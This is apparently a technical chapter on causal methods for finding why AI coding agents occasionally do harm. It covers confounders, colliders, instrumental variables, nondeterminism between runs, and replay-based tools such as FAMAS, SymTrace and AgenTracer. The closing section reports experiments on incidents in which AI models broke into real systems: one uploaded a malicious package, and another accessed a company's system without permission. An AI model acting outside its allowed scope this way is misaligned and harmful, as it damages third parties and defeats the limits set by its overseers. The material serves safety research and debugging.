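Users are another source of confounding because they choose their own permission settings. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new users fully automated approval in about 20% of sessions. Resilient Cyber reports that the figure was over 40% by 750 sessions. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study, attributes part of this increase to users adjusting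 the product to their preferences.

Experience could bias the comparison in either direction. Experienced users may take on more ambitious work, which would make automatic approval look more dangerous than it is. They may also write clearer instructions and keep better backups, which would make it look safer than it is. Comparing each user's runs with the setting on and off controls for traits that stay the same, but it needs many runs per user. One Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, an average of fewer than two sessions each. A developer who wants to make this comparison should sample whole user histories instead of separate runs.

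Even that comparison is misleading if users change the setting in response to danger. Suppose 10% of projects are fragile, and their runs fail ten times as often as those of other projects, whatever the approval setting. Everyone starts with automatic approval. Every fragile project has a near miss, and half of their users then switch to manual approval. Nobody else switches. All the runs with manual approval then come from fragile projects, and they fail almost seven times as often as the runs with automatic approval, even though the setting has no effect on failures.

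Comparing only runs that follow a near miss removes this bias and gives a correct estimate of the effect of the setting in the current run. But months of automatic approval could also have caused the near misses, so the same adjustment would hide part of the setting's long-term effect.

Model versions change over time, along with defaults, tasks and users. If a new version fails half as often and is released with automatic approval switched on, automatic approval may appear to prevent failures. Comparing runs of the same version from the same month helps, provided that automatic approval was on in some runs and off in others. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) describes a similar problem in research that compared one agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet with another running DeepSeek-V3. Any difference could come from the model or from the software around it.

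### Run length as exposure

A longer run gives an agent more opportunities to do harm, but the link between run length and failure depends on the type of failure. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) studied 914 failed runs in which a coding agent made a bad edit. Coherence collapse, the type of failure the paper is named after, accounted for 21.7% of the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% of the longest. Another type, in which the agent wrote a nearly correct fix and then spoiled it, stayed at around 10 to 11% regardless of length.

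When a harm can happen at any command, comparing approval settings by failures per command can give a different result from comparing them by failures per run. The approval setting may change the length of a run, because an agent that never waits for a person can keep going. Suppose automatic approval doubles the number of commands in a run and each command is equally risky under either setting. The risk per run doubles, while the risk per command stays the same. Someone choosing a default needs the risk per run, or better still the risk per completed task, while the risk per command is the right measure of whether the agent behaves more recklessly.

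### When adjusting hides a real effect

In the last example, run length is a *mediator*, a step through which the setting has its effect. Adjusting for a mediator is the opposite mistake to ignoring a confounder. It violates the part of the back-door condition that rules out adjusting for effects of the suspected cause.

Suppose a developer gives the agent a database client in a random half of 200,000 runs. With the client, agents change a database in 10,000 runs, 40 of which fail. Without it, they have to find another way to change a database and do so in only 1,000 runs, four of which fail. No other runs fail. Offering the client multiplies the risk of failure by ten, but among runs that changed a database, the failure rate is 0.4% in both groups. Adjusting for whether a run changed a database would therefore make offering the client look harmless.

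A badly chosen observation point causes the same error. If the developer checks "the tools on offer included a database client" at the first command that changes a database, that predicate's Increase is zero. The developer should check settings at the start of the run, even though later observation points work better for predicates about the agent's actions. Similarly, if automatic approval leads agents to delete folders without inspecting them, elimination discards part of that setting's effect along with the runs in which B is true.

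Developers can't always tell whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. An agent's plan at step 2, for example, may reflect the difficulty of the task, the available tools, or both. A useful default when estimating the effect of a setting is to adjust only for facts fixed before the run. For the effect of an action, the developer can adjust for anything that happened before the action.

### Studying only the flagged runs

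After a two-stage search for failures, analysing only the traces that the filter flagged can create an association between a condition and failure, even if every label is correct. A developer might limit the analysis this way because a model has already read those traces.

Suppose automatic approval is on in half of a collection of one million runs, and each half contains 125 failures, so the setting has no effect on the failure rate in the whole collection. The filter keeps every failure. It also keeps 2% of the successes with automatic approval on and 0.5% of those with it off, perhaps because it reacts to long stretches without a human message. The flagged runs then include about 10,000 successes with the setting on and 2,500 with it off. Among these flagged runs, the failure rate is 1.2% with the setting on and 4.8% with it off, so automatic approval appears to cut the risk by about three-quarters.

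In the causal diagram, arrows go from both the approval setting and failure to "the filter flagged the run." A factor with two causes like this is a *collider*. It creates no association between its causes if the developer ignores it, but selecting runs by it makes them statistically associated. Collections of user complaints or incident reports can have the same defect, because whether someone reports a run may depend on both the setting and the harm. The remedy is to draw the comparison runs from all successes, with known sampling rates.

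### Settings that never vary within a task type

Stratifying works in the central example because people used both approval settings for both kinds of work. Suppose instead that automatic approval had been on in all 300,000 infrastructure runs and off in all 700,000 small edits. With the same failure rates for each kind of work, the risk ratio between the settings would be 6. We could not tell from the data whether the setting, the work or some combination caused the difference. A regression might still produce an estimate, but it would depend entirely on the model's assumptions.

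Baah, Podgurski and Harrold (2011) address this problem for program tests in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*. Their method needs some tests that execute a statement and others that reach the branch before it but skip the statement. They call it *lack of overlap* when one of these groups is missing, and *lack of balance* when both exist but differ in what else they executed. They reduce imbalance by matching similar tests, and estimate the missing results when overlap is lacking. They report that both techniques made fault localization more effective.

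Bai, Sun and Podgurski (2015), in *The Importance of Being Positive in Causal Statistical Fault Localization*, distinguish structural gaps from random ones. For an agent, a gap is structural if a company forbids automatic approval on production servers, and random if the setting was allowed but nobody happened to use it. More traces could fill a random gap, but a structural one will remain until the rule changes. Bai and colleagues proved that random gaps can make the 2010 linear model perform worse, while structural ones don't. Their result is about ranking program statements, so it can't be used to estimate what automatic approval would do on servers where it is forbidden.

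As the developer adds confounders, each group contains fewer failures and random gaps become more common. With 100 task types, the 250 failures average 2.5 per type. The developer can account for many confounders at once with a *propensity score*, the predicted chance that a run has the setting on, given everything known beforehand. The developer compares runs that have the setting on with runs that have it off and similar scores. Runs with scores close to 0 or 1 are left out because few runs with similar scores have the opposite setting. The result applies only to the kinds of runs that remain.

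Before trusting an adjusted comparison, the developer should check whether the groups have similar users, projects and tools. Across 228 faulty program versions, Küçük and colleagues found that greater imbalance between groups went with a longer search for the fault. UniVal still usually led to the fault sooner than Ochiai did.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose some factor is *a* times as common in runs with the setting on as in the others, and multiplies the failure rate by *b*. The largest risk ratio it could produce on its own is

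a × b ÷ (a + b − 1)

In the central example, infrastructure work is 9.3 times as common when automatic approval is on, and it multiplies the failure rate by 6. The formula gives a limit of 3.9, so task type is strong enough to explain the observed ratio of 3.5.

If *a* and *b* are equal, the smallest value that could explain a risk ratio R is

R + √(R × (R − 1))

Epidemiologists call this the *E-value*. It is about 6.5 for automatic approval and about 215 for B, whose risk ratio is 108. A hidden confounder is therefore a much less likely explanation for B, but still a possible one. Strong confounders may be more common in software than in medicine, because one line in a project template can change an agent's behaviour in nearly every run that uses it. For example, a note that wrongly describes a folder as disposable could both make agents skip the inspection and make the deletion harmful.

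Confounding can also produce a risk ratio of 1 for a condition that does cause failures. If the people who use automatic approval for infrastructure work also keep better backups, the backups could hide a real danger. A protective factor with an E-value of only about 2.4 could hide a 50% increase in risk. So the evidence that automatic approval is safe (the table at the start of this section) is weaker than the evidence that uninspected deletions are dangerous (B's risk ratio).

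Another easy check is to test whether automatic approval predicts an outcome it can't affect, such as whether the project already contained an exposed password when the run began. If it still does after adjustment, the groups differ in some way that the adjustment didn't account for.

### Changed defaults as natural experiments

Sometimes a setting changes for reasons unrelated to the work. If a developer makes automatic approval the default for accounts created from 1 June, people who signed up on 31 May and 1 June should be similar except for their defaults. We can then compare the two groups' failure rates without listing every reason people choose a setting.

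Many users will override the default, so the comparison shows only a diluted effect. Suppose automatic approval is on in 20% of runs under the old default and 70% under the new one, and failures rise from 25 to 30 per 100,000 runs. The estimated effect of the setting is

change in failure rate ÷ change in the share of runs with the setting on

or 5 ÷ 0.5, which is 10 extra failures per 100,000 runs. This is the *instrumental variable* method, with the default as the instrument. It assumes that the default affects failures only through the approval setting, and that nothing else affects both the default and failures. A new model released on the same day would violate the second assumption. The estimate also applies only to runs whose setting depends on the default, so it says little about users who would choose automatic approval anyway.

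If other things changed at the same time as the default, a group whose default stayed the same can serve as a comparison. Suppose failures rise from 25 to 30 per 100,000 among users with the new default and fall from 25 to 20 among the rest. The *difference-in-differences* estimate of the effect of changing the default is an increase of 10 per 100,000, before allowing for users who override it. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have followed the same trend had the default not changed.

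Natural experiments require many runs when failures are rare. With 500,000 runs under each default, a rise from 25 to 30 failures per 100,000 runs means 150 failures instead of 125, which could easily be chance. The developer would need about 1.7 million runs under each default for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. Deliberately randomizing the setting itself, rather than its default, requires fewer runs because users can't override it and shrink the difference between the groups.

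### Whether prediction is enough

For monitoring, a developer largely doesn't need to know whether a condition causes failures or only predicts them. Someone who reads only traces with automatic approval on will find failures twice as often as someone who reads traces at random, whether or not the setting causes them.

A condition that predicts failure without causing it is a poor target for a fix. In the central example, turning off automatic approval would prevent none of the 250 failures, and people would have to supervise 300,000 more runs. Adding protection to infrastructure work would be a more promising first step.

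In a medical example that Siebert recounts, models trained on historical records predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but fewer of these patients had died because doctors treated them more intensively. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed intensive care would have withheld the treatment that kept them alive. Agents with access to production databases might similarly have few failures because their owners keep backups and restrict commands. A developer who concluded that production access was safe might remove those protections.

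Even for monitoring, a predictor that doesn't cause failures can stop working when people's habits change. If automatic approval became the default and everyone kept it, the failure rate among runs with the setting on would fall from 0.05% to the base rate of 0.025%. The setting would then be useless for choosing which traces to read, although the agent had not changed.

Acting on an uncertain cause can still be reasonable if the fix takes little time or effort. Listing a folder's contents before deleting it takes an agent a few seconds, and B's link with failure is strong enough to justify requiring that step before anyone has ruled out every confounder. Requiring human approval for hundreds of thousands of runs needs much better evidence.

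## Nondeterminism: runs of the same task that end differently

Running the same task many times also holds confounders fixed, because the request, the project and the settings stay the same. This helps only if some runs fail and others succeed. Agents are often inconsistent enough for that, but this also means a dangerous condition can be present in a run that ends harmlessly.

### Why identical runs diverge

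A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same input gives the same output every time.

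Rounding can make runs of the same task differ. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digits can affect which one the model picks. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) also lists load balancing, which sends requests to different machines, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision.

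*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example of a small early difference between two runs leading to different outcomes. In both runs, the same agent worked at temperature 0 to add a feature to the web framework Django. The first 93 tokens were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code." In the first run, the agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

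Tools and environments also cause variation. Between runs, a search engine may start returning different pages, or colleagues may change a shared database. In *ContractBench* (2026), 86.6% of 733 model-task combinations had the same result in every run. Most of the variation came from a few tasks that depended on timing, such as one in which login credentials changed while the server was limiting the rate of requests.

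Providers can also update a model, or the software around it, without changing its name. Unlike the other sources of nondeterminism, such an update has a lasting effect. If a run failed in March and 20 reruns in June all succeed, the first run may have been bad luck, or an update may have removed the problem. Recording the date and the most exact version available helps, as does rerunning failures soon after they happen. Repeating a fixed set of tasks every week can reveal a change in common behaviour, but not in behaviour that occurs once in 4,000 runs.

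Some of the apparent variation between runs comes from the labeller. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) reports that when two agents repeated all their tasks, their success rates had standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 percentage points. When a model judged the same finished traces three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79 points. Two runs with different labels may therefore have ended the same way, and their labels are worth checking by hand before looking for the cause of the difference.

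### How often the outcome changes

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two harnesses, at two temperatures, ten times each on 500 coding tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of the ten benchmark scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the setup. Setting the temperature to 0 did not make the scores more stable. In one setup it also lowered the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%, so a developer who reran failures at temperature 0 could be studying a noticeably different agent.

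*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) points out that two runs of a benchmark can have nearly the same success rate even when many tasks succeed in one run and fail in the other. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks on average. In five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so about 37% of tasks had both successes and failures. For a stronger model, the figure was about 27%.

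More capable models may be more consistent. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same outcome in all three runs on 93% of database tasks, compared with 78 to 79% for DeepSeek-3.2 and GPT-4o. Mustahsan and colleagues found that consistency depends on task difficulty as well as the model.

These figures cover ordinary task failures. Success in three out of three runs is almost no evidence about rare harm, because that result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 63%. A task that an agent completes all three times could easily still end in a deletion once in 4,000 runs.

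### Why a success does not clear a condition

Liblit and colleagues (2005) call a bug *deterministic* with respect to a predicate if every run in which the predicate is true fails, which gives the predicate a Failure score of 1. If some of those runs succeed, the bug is nondeterministic with respect to it. The same bug can therefore be deterministic for one predicate but not for another.

In the invented collection, 6% of runs fail when B ("the agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first") is true, and 27% fail when B is true on a shared disk. A more detailed predicate might raise the rate further, but it would rarely reach 100%, because the model chooses its next action partly at random. The predicate "the agent sent a command that deletes a shared database" would come close, but only because it restates the failure.

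If a predicate always caused failure, a single success with it true would rule it out as the cause. This test doesn't work for B, because runs with B fail only 6% of the time, even though that is 108 times the 0.056% failure rate of runs in which the agent inspected what it deleted. If the failure rate were 6%, 50 runs would all succeed less than 5% of the time, so 50 successes and no failures would be reasonable evidence against that rate. Automatic approval has a failure rate of 0.05%, so equally strong evidence would take about 6,000 successes and no failures.

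### What repeated runs of one task can show

Comparing failing and passing runs of the same task removes differences between tasks from the comparison. For example, if an agent reads a migration script in every run of a hard task, reading it can't explain why only some of those runs failed.

Repeated runs also contain something close to a randomized experiment. Up to the first point where two runs differ, the model has read the same text, so nothing in that text can explain the difference. In the Django example, chance determined whether the agent searched one file or a directory. Over many repeats, the developer could compare the failure rates after each choice without adjusting for anything earlier. Later choices are harder to compare because they depend on earlier ones.

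This fair comparison is usually possible only near the start of a run. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs typically diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For one agent at the normal temperature, the median point of divergence was the fifth token. Many of these differences are only in wording, so it is more useful to compare runs at the first different action than at the first different token.

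Repeating a task can't reveal the effect of anything that stays the same in every run. For example, a setting such as automatic approval would be on in all the runs or in none, so its Increase would be zero even if it caused most of the failures. Comparing runs of the same task is therefore better for studying the agent's actions than its settings. A developer can combine the comparisons from many tasks, but only tasks with both successes and failures add information.

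### How FAMAS scores repeated runs

FAMAS, the 2025 system from Ge and colleagues, applies this idea to a single failure. After repeating the failed task 20 times, it scores each action in the original run:

score = α × K × (1 + β) × (1 + γ)

K is the Kulczynski2 formula, except that an action that occurs f times in a run adds 0.9^(f − 1) to the count instead of 1. An action that occurs five times, for example, adds 0.66. This reduces the influence of actions that agents repeat constantly.

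The factors β and γ adjust for some agents acting much more often than others. β is the action's share of everything done across all runs by the agent that took it. γ is the number of runs that contain the action divided by the number in which that agent did anything. Both count successful runs, so they also raise the scores of harmless routine actions.

The last factor, α, favours actions that the agent repeated in the original failure. If an action occurred f times there,

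α = 1 + log f ÷ log(1 ÷ 0.9)

The factor α has a surprisingly large effect. It is 1 for an action that occurred once, 7.6 for one that occurred twice and 11.4 for one that occurred three times, while the other factors together can't exceed 4.

In an invented example, one agent has 21 runs of 20 actions each, and 11 of the runs fail. The agent deletes a database once in every failed run and never in a successful one. It also opens the same configuration file twice in every run.

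| | Deleting the database | Opening the file |
|---|---|---|
| K | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| α | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| (1 + β) × (1 + γ) | 1.56 | 2.20 |
| Score | 1.6 | 12.7 |

The harmless action scores eight times as high, although the deletion separates failures from successes perfectly. The formula suits failures in which an agent keeps retrying something that doesn't work. For a single destructive command, a developer should probably leave out α.

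### Results on the Who&When benchmark

Ge and colleagues tested FAMAS on Who&When, a set of 184 logs of failed runs in which human experts had marked the agent and action responsible. Automatically generated systems produced 126 of the logs, which have at most about ten steps, and one hand-built system produced the other 58, which have up to 65. The last column of the table gives the best result from three ways of prompting GPT-4o to read the log without the correct answer.

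| | FAMAS | Random choice | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, all logs | 57.61% | 23.71% | 51.85% |
| Action, all logs | 29.35% | 14.36% | 13.54% |
| Action, short logs | 23.81% | 19.06% | 16.59% |
| Action, long logs | 41.38% | 4.16% | 8.77% |

Most of the advantage comes from the long logs. On the short ones, FAMAS found the right action only slightly more often than random choice would. It also named the right agent only a little more often than GPT-4o did, even though GPT-4o read just one log.

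The time per failure averaged about 105 minutes, ranging from 38 minutes for the short logs to 248 for the long ones. Fewer repeats would save much of this time. FAMAS identified an average of 46 actions correctly with five repeats and 50.8 with 15, compared with 54 with all 20. Ge and colleagues ran the repeats on their own reconstructions of the systems, which may not have behaved exactly like the originals.

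An answer counted as correct only if the marked action ranked first with no ties. This explains how the version of FAMAS that used the Tarantula formula could score 2.17% (four of 184 logs) when random choice scored 14.36%. Tarantula often produces ties, particularly when every repeat fails, and breaking them at random would have raised its score. The low score therefore shows that Tarantula often ranked actions equally, not that it usually ranked a wrong one first.

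Newer systems have done well on the benchmark without repeating any tasks. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) had several model evaluators criticise a judge's answers, then trained the judge on their criticism. A small open model trained this way found the right agent in 69.05% of the short logs and the right step in 38.10%. On the long logs, the method's best results in any setup were 62.50% for the agent and 37.50% for the step.

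Xia and colleagues trained on part of the benchmark and did not compare their system with FAMAS. Judging by their percentages, they tested on only 42 short logs and 24 long ones. The results suggest that, for short runs, reading a single log now works better than repeating the task, but it is unclear which works better for long runs.

### Errors that the agent repaired

Agents often correct their own mistakes, so comparing failed runs with successful ones can be misleading. An agent might break a configuration file in three runs, repair it in two, and fail in the third. The action that broke the file would appear in two successes and only one failure, so it would look fairly safe in a simple count.

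SkillMorph, the 2026 system from Ge and colleagues that revises an agent's written guidance, counts such actions differently. It uses a language model to check whether each action in a successful run introduced an error, based on the few steps before and after it. If the action did, that occurrence counts as evidence of failure. In the example, the action now has three pieces of failure evidence and none of success. If no other run has any failure evidence, the action's Ochiai score rises from 0.58 to 1.

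The language model only has to decide whether an error appeared right after the action, which is easier than working out why a long run failed. SkillMorph also counts an action at most once per run for each kind of evidence, so retries don't dominate the ranking as they can in FAMAS. It adds up the evidence for each task separately and then pools it across tasks, which lowers the score of an action that is common in successful runs of other tasks.

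None of the study's component tests removed the rule about repaired errors, so the rule's contribution is unknown. One test did remove repetition, using one run per task in each round instead of three. Success on unseen tasks fell from 92.24% to 87.69% on the main benchmark and from 93.33% to 77.78% on a smaller one. That version had a third as many runs to learn from, so the drop doesn't show that repeating tasks is better than adding new ones.

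For rare harm, the equivalent of a repaired error is a near miss. For example, an agent may try to delete a shared database and fail because it lacks permission or a person refuses the request. These runs count as successes, but they may involve the same bad decision as the failures and be much more common. A developer could analyse them as a separate outcome. Merging them with the failures would be a mistake for some predicates, such as whether the run required manual approval. A person can refuse a request only when the agent has to ask, so manual approval would seem to cause near misses.

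### Three student projects at Delft

Three bachelor's theses at Delft University of Technology in 2026 applied fault localization to repeated runs of HyperAgent, a system in which separate agents plan, search code, edit it and run tests. All three relied on a language model to decide where each failure began.

Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tried to identify the faulty agent role from 20 runs of each of five tasks. Most roles take part in nearly every run, so whether a role took part would rarely distinguish failures from successes. Nguyen used the number of messages instead, but this barely separated the roles. On a task with 11 failures and nine successes, the top four scores ranged from 0.722 to 0.741.

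Counting only messages that resembled the final code worked better. It ranked the right role first in three of the five tasks, though it never identified the top three roles correctly. Using more runs did not reliably help. With plain message counts, two of the formulas gave the right role in two tasks with 10 or 15 runs, but in only one with all 20. Nguyen suggests that inconsistent answers from the model judge may be the cause. With five tasks, one changed answer moves accuracy by 20 percentage points.

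Duminică's study of event sequences included 186 runs of one task, 115 successes and 71 failures. In 27 of the 42 failures that contained the top-ranked sequence, the judge decided that the sequence included the first mistake. It never decided this for randomly chosen stretches of the same runs. When Duminică pooled HyperAgent's runs on different tasks, the top sequence included the first mistake in only two of nine failures. This fits the idea that comparing runs of the same task removes irrelevant differences, but nine failures are too few to be sure.

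*Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?* (Schouwenaars, 2026) used 165, 81 and 96 runs of three tasks, with success rates from 33% to 70%. The Who&When dataset was unsuitable because it contains only failures. Each predicate combined an agent, a type of action and the part of the run where the action occurred. With each run divided into 39 equal parts, the top-ranked result covered 27.8% of the faulty combinations of agent and action, compared with 1.4% when timing was ignored. No single result could have covered more than 31.9%.

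Timing helped mainly because the planning agent's instructions tended to be at fault at the very beginning of a run, when the agent made a bad plan, or at the very end, when it stopped too early. But Schouwenaars chose the number of parts using the same three tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks. Three other ways of dividing the runs gave no consistent improvement.

### Why repetition fails for rare harm

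In all these studies, repeating a task could be expected to produce more failures. At the base rate of the invented collection, 20 repeats have only a 0.5% chance of producing even one. The real chance is probably higher, because a task that has already failed once is likely to fail more often than average.

| Failure rate on this task | Chance of another failure in 20 repeats |
|---|---|
| 0.025% (the base rate) | 0.5% |
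| 1% | 18% |
| 6% | 71% |
| 27% | 99.8% |

A developer could find out which row is closest by repeating all 250 failed tasks 20 times each. If these tasks were no riskier than average, the 5,000 repeats would produce about one failure. If each had a 1% failure rate, they would produce about 50. The repeats would have to run in a sealed copy of the original environment to protect real data, and because the first run may have destroyed the database the task needs. Many traces do not contain enough information to rebuild that environment.

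Even if all 20 repeats succeed, they can show which actions are routine. Suppose the original trace contains 100 different actions and 60 of them also occur in the successes. The other 40 each occur in one failure and no successes, so we can't use the counts to distinguish the harmful decision from harmless oddities. At the base rate, getting ten more failures of one task would take about 40,000 repeats. FAMAS needed almost seven minutes for each repeat of a long task, so running 40,000 one after another would take about 190 days.

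For most rare failures, a developer therefore has to pool runs from different tasks and adjust for the differences between them. The collection may already contain some useful repeats, because people often give an agent the same request more than once. Comparing a failure with successes from the same user and project removes some of the differences without requiring new runs.

The other option is to restart the agent from a point in the trace shortly before the harmful action. If 6% of the continuations from that point fail, 20 restarts have a 71% chance of producing at least one more failure, even if the whole task fails only once in 4,000 runs.

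## Testing a suspected condition by changing it

Restarting an agent from a recorded point also lets a developer test a suspected condition by changing it and seeing whether the agent still does harm. Until someone does this, even the top-ranked predicate is only a hypothesis. In *Causality-Guided Adaptive Interventional Debugging*, Fariha, Nath and Meliou (2020) studied a database library that occasionally crashed when a program opened a connection. Statistical debugging produced 14 predicates associated with the crash, but only three were causally connected to it. The others were symptoms or happened to occur at the same time.

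### Restarting with and without an edit

The test has five steps:

1. Choose a failed run and a point shortly before the harmful action.
2. Restore the agent's context and its environment to that point.
3. Change one condition and let the same model continue, many times.
4. Restart the same number of times without the change.
5. Compare the failure rates of the two groups.

Suppose the coding agent is about to delete a folder on a shared disk without inspecting it. The developer adds a listing of the folder's contents to the context in 100 restarts and leaves another 100 unedited. The agent destroys data in 6 of the edited restarts and 30 of the unedited ones. Adding the listing therefore reduces the rate of data destruction by an estimated 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14 to 34.

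Of the 100 unedited restarts, 70 ended well simply because the model acted differently the second time. Without these restarts for comparison, the edit would look far more effective than it was. The developer would see only that the original run failed and 94 of the 100 edited restarts ended well, and might conclude that the listing nearly always prevents the harm.

The right comparison depends on the edit. If the developer changes something the agent reads, the agent in the unedited runs should make its decision again from the original context. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) calls this a "null intervention." If the developer replaces the agent's action with a different one, the unedited runs should keep the original action, and only what follows should vary. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this and calls it a "paired placebo."

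*ReplayRCA* uses five continuations for each version. If the success rate is 50% for both versions, the standard error of the difference is about 32 percentage points. Five continuations are therefore too few to judge a single edit, but they can be enough for an average over many failed runs.

### What plain reruns repair by chance

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures disappear without any repair. They gave 200 web tasks to each of three multi-agent systems and collected 536 failures. When they reran the failed tasks from the beginning, 67.97% of the reruns failed in the same way. Plain reruns, with up to three attempts per failure, "repaired" 6.90% of the failures. Two methods that gave the agents feedback on their failed answers repaired fewer, 4.29% and 3.73%. Without plain reruns for comparison, anyone testing these methods could have credited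 the feedback with repairs that would have happened by chance.

Successful runs can also fail by chance when repeated. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, with the model at temperature 0, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once.

A correct answer may not mean that the agents fixed the problem. In one task, they had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they guessed 30% from general historical patterns, and the benchmark accepted the answer.

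Luan and colleagues built SymTrace, a tool that records every response from the model and its tools so that a replay can hold the earlier part of a run fixed. SymTrace restarts the system, checks that each request matches the original, and supplies the recorded response. At the chosen point it switches to live responses. Replaying runs this way raised the share of attempts with the same failure from 67.97% to 80.78%. The gain was about 10 percentage points when the replay preserved only two or three steps and 26 when it preserved at least nine. SymTrace can't control what happens after the switch. In one replay, Wikipedia rejected a request that it had answered in the original run.

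The researchers also tested a repair method that looks for a suspicious step, replays the run up to it and adds an instruction suited to the problem. One attempt with this method repaired 20.15% of the failures, while one replay from a random step, without evidence about what had gone wrong, repaired 3.73%. Restarting partway through a run therefore explains little of the gain. Restarting from the same suspicious steps without the added instruction would be a closer comparison, though, because agents may recover more easily from some steps than others. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of choosing the right step from the benefit of the instruction.

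### Forerunners in software

*Causal Testing* (Johnson, Brun and Meliou, 2020) applied the same idea to ordinary programs. Its tool, Holmes, makes small changes to the input of a failing test until it finds very similar inputs that pass. In one example, a function that converts text to numbers fails on "0Xfade" but works on "0xfade". Because only the capital X differs, the programmer can trace the failure to an "if" statement that doesn't recognise the prefix "0X". Johnson and colleagues examined 330 real bugs and judged that the method could be applied to 71% of them. The method could help a developer identify the cause in 77% of those.

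One passing test is informative here because the program gives the same result every time. Fariha and colleagues studied programs that fail intermittently, which are more like agents. Their method starts with predicates that are true in every failure and in no success, and uses the order of events to work out which could have caused which. It then changes several predicates at once, for example by delaying a function or altering its return value. If the failure stops, the group contains a cause, and the method splits the group to find it. If the failure still occurs, the method drops the whole group. In their worked example, the method finds the three causal predicates among 11 candidates in eight rounds.

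Fariha and colleagues allow only changes that leave the program in a consistent state. For example, making a salary-update function return "OK" without updating the salary could cause new errors elsewhere. Editing an agent's trace can create similar inconsistencies. If a developer inserts a message saying that a backup exists when there is none, the agent may look for the backup and find that the message was false.

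The method's other assumptions are too strict for agents. It would discard B, "the agent deleted a file or folder without inspecting it first," before any test, because B is true in 1,880 successes and absent from 130 failures. The method also drops a predicate if the program fails even once after the change, but an agent might still delete data for an unrelated reason. Comparing failure rates avoids both problems. Testing conditions in groups is still useful. If changing eight conditions together barely affects the failure rate, the developer can set all eight aside, unless some of the changes increase the risk and offset others that reduce it.

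### Replay in AgenTracer

*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used replay to label the decisive mistake in failed agent runs. A language model given the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system reruns everything after it. If the run still fails, the model proposes a correction to the second step, and so on. The system labels the first step whose correction leads to success as the decisive mistake.

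The published algorithm makes one edited replay per step and no unedited ones, so it can label an early step as the cause when a replay succeeds by chance. If every replay had a 10% chance of success regardless of the correction, one of the first ten steps would be labeled as the cause 65% of the time. Zhang and colleagues also insert faults into successful runs and label the fault as the cause if the run fails. This method has the same weakness, since some of those runs might have failed when rerun without the fault. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, which used different systems and tasks, 85 of 162 reruns of successful runs failed with no fault added.

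Having a model that knows the answer correct the agent's action also doesn't test a condition. If a better command makes a failed run succeed, the original command mattered, but the developer still doesn't know why the agent chose it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) distinguishes between substituting an ideal action in this way and resampling the agent's own decision.

The labels were still good enough to train on. Zhang and colleagues collected more than 2,000 labelled traces and trained a small model on them, which outperformed much larger models on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18.18%. Its feedback also improved the performance of existing multi-agent systems by 4.8 to 14.2%.

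### Anthropic's experiments on real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic used edited restarts to investigate the incidents in which its models broke into real systems. One hypothesis was that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious package because it believed the internet was simulated. Consistent with this, in simulated versions of the incident, every run with a severely harmful action also contained a claim that the environment or the people in it were fake.

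To test the hypothesis, Anthropic restarted the model just before it committed to the upload and added signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, to an earlier tool result. The share of continuations in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside its test environment in about 45% of continuations, roughly the same as without the edit, so making it doubt that it was in a simulation was not enough to stop it.

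Anthropic got a different result with a stronger edit, which added one line stating that the server was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it. A developer who tests only a weak version of a condition could wrongly conclude that the condition has no effect.

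The timing of an edit also mattered. Anthropic inserted a message reminding Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task.

| Model turns since the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

In its incident, Claude Opus 4.7 instead recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Anthropic tested evidence about whether the company was real separately from evidence about permission.

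| Edit to the transcript | Continuations that acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

With the notice, nearly all the remaining actions only read information. The missing permission therefore seems to have mattered much more for Opus 4.7 than whether the target was real.

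Even without edits, restarting a run can show whether its outcome was typical. A third model, which Anthropic used for internal research, had stopped its attack after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original good outcome may have been luck.

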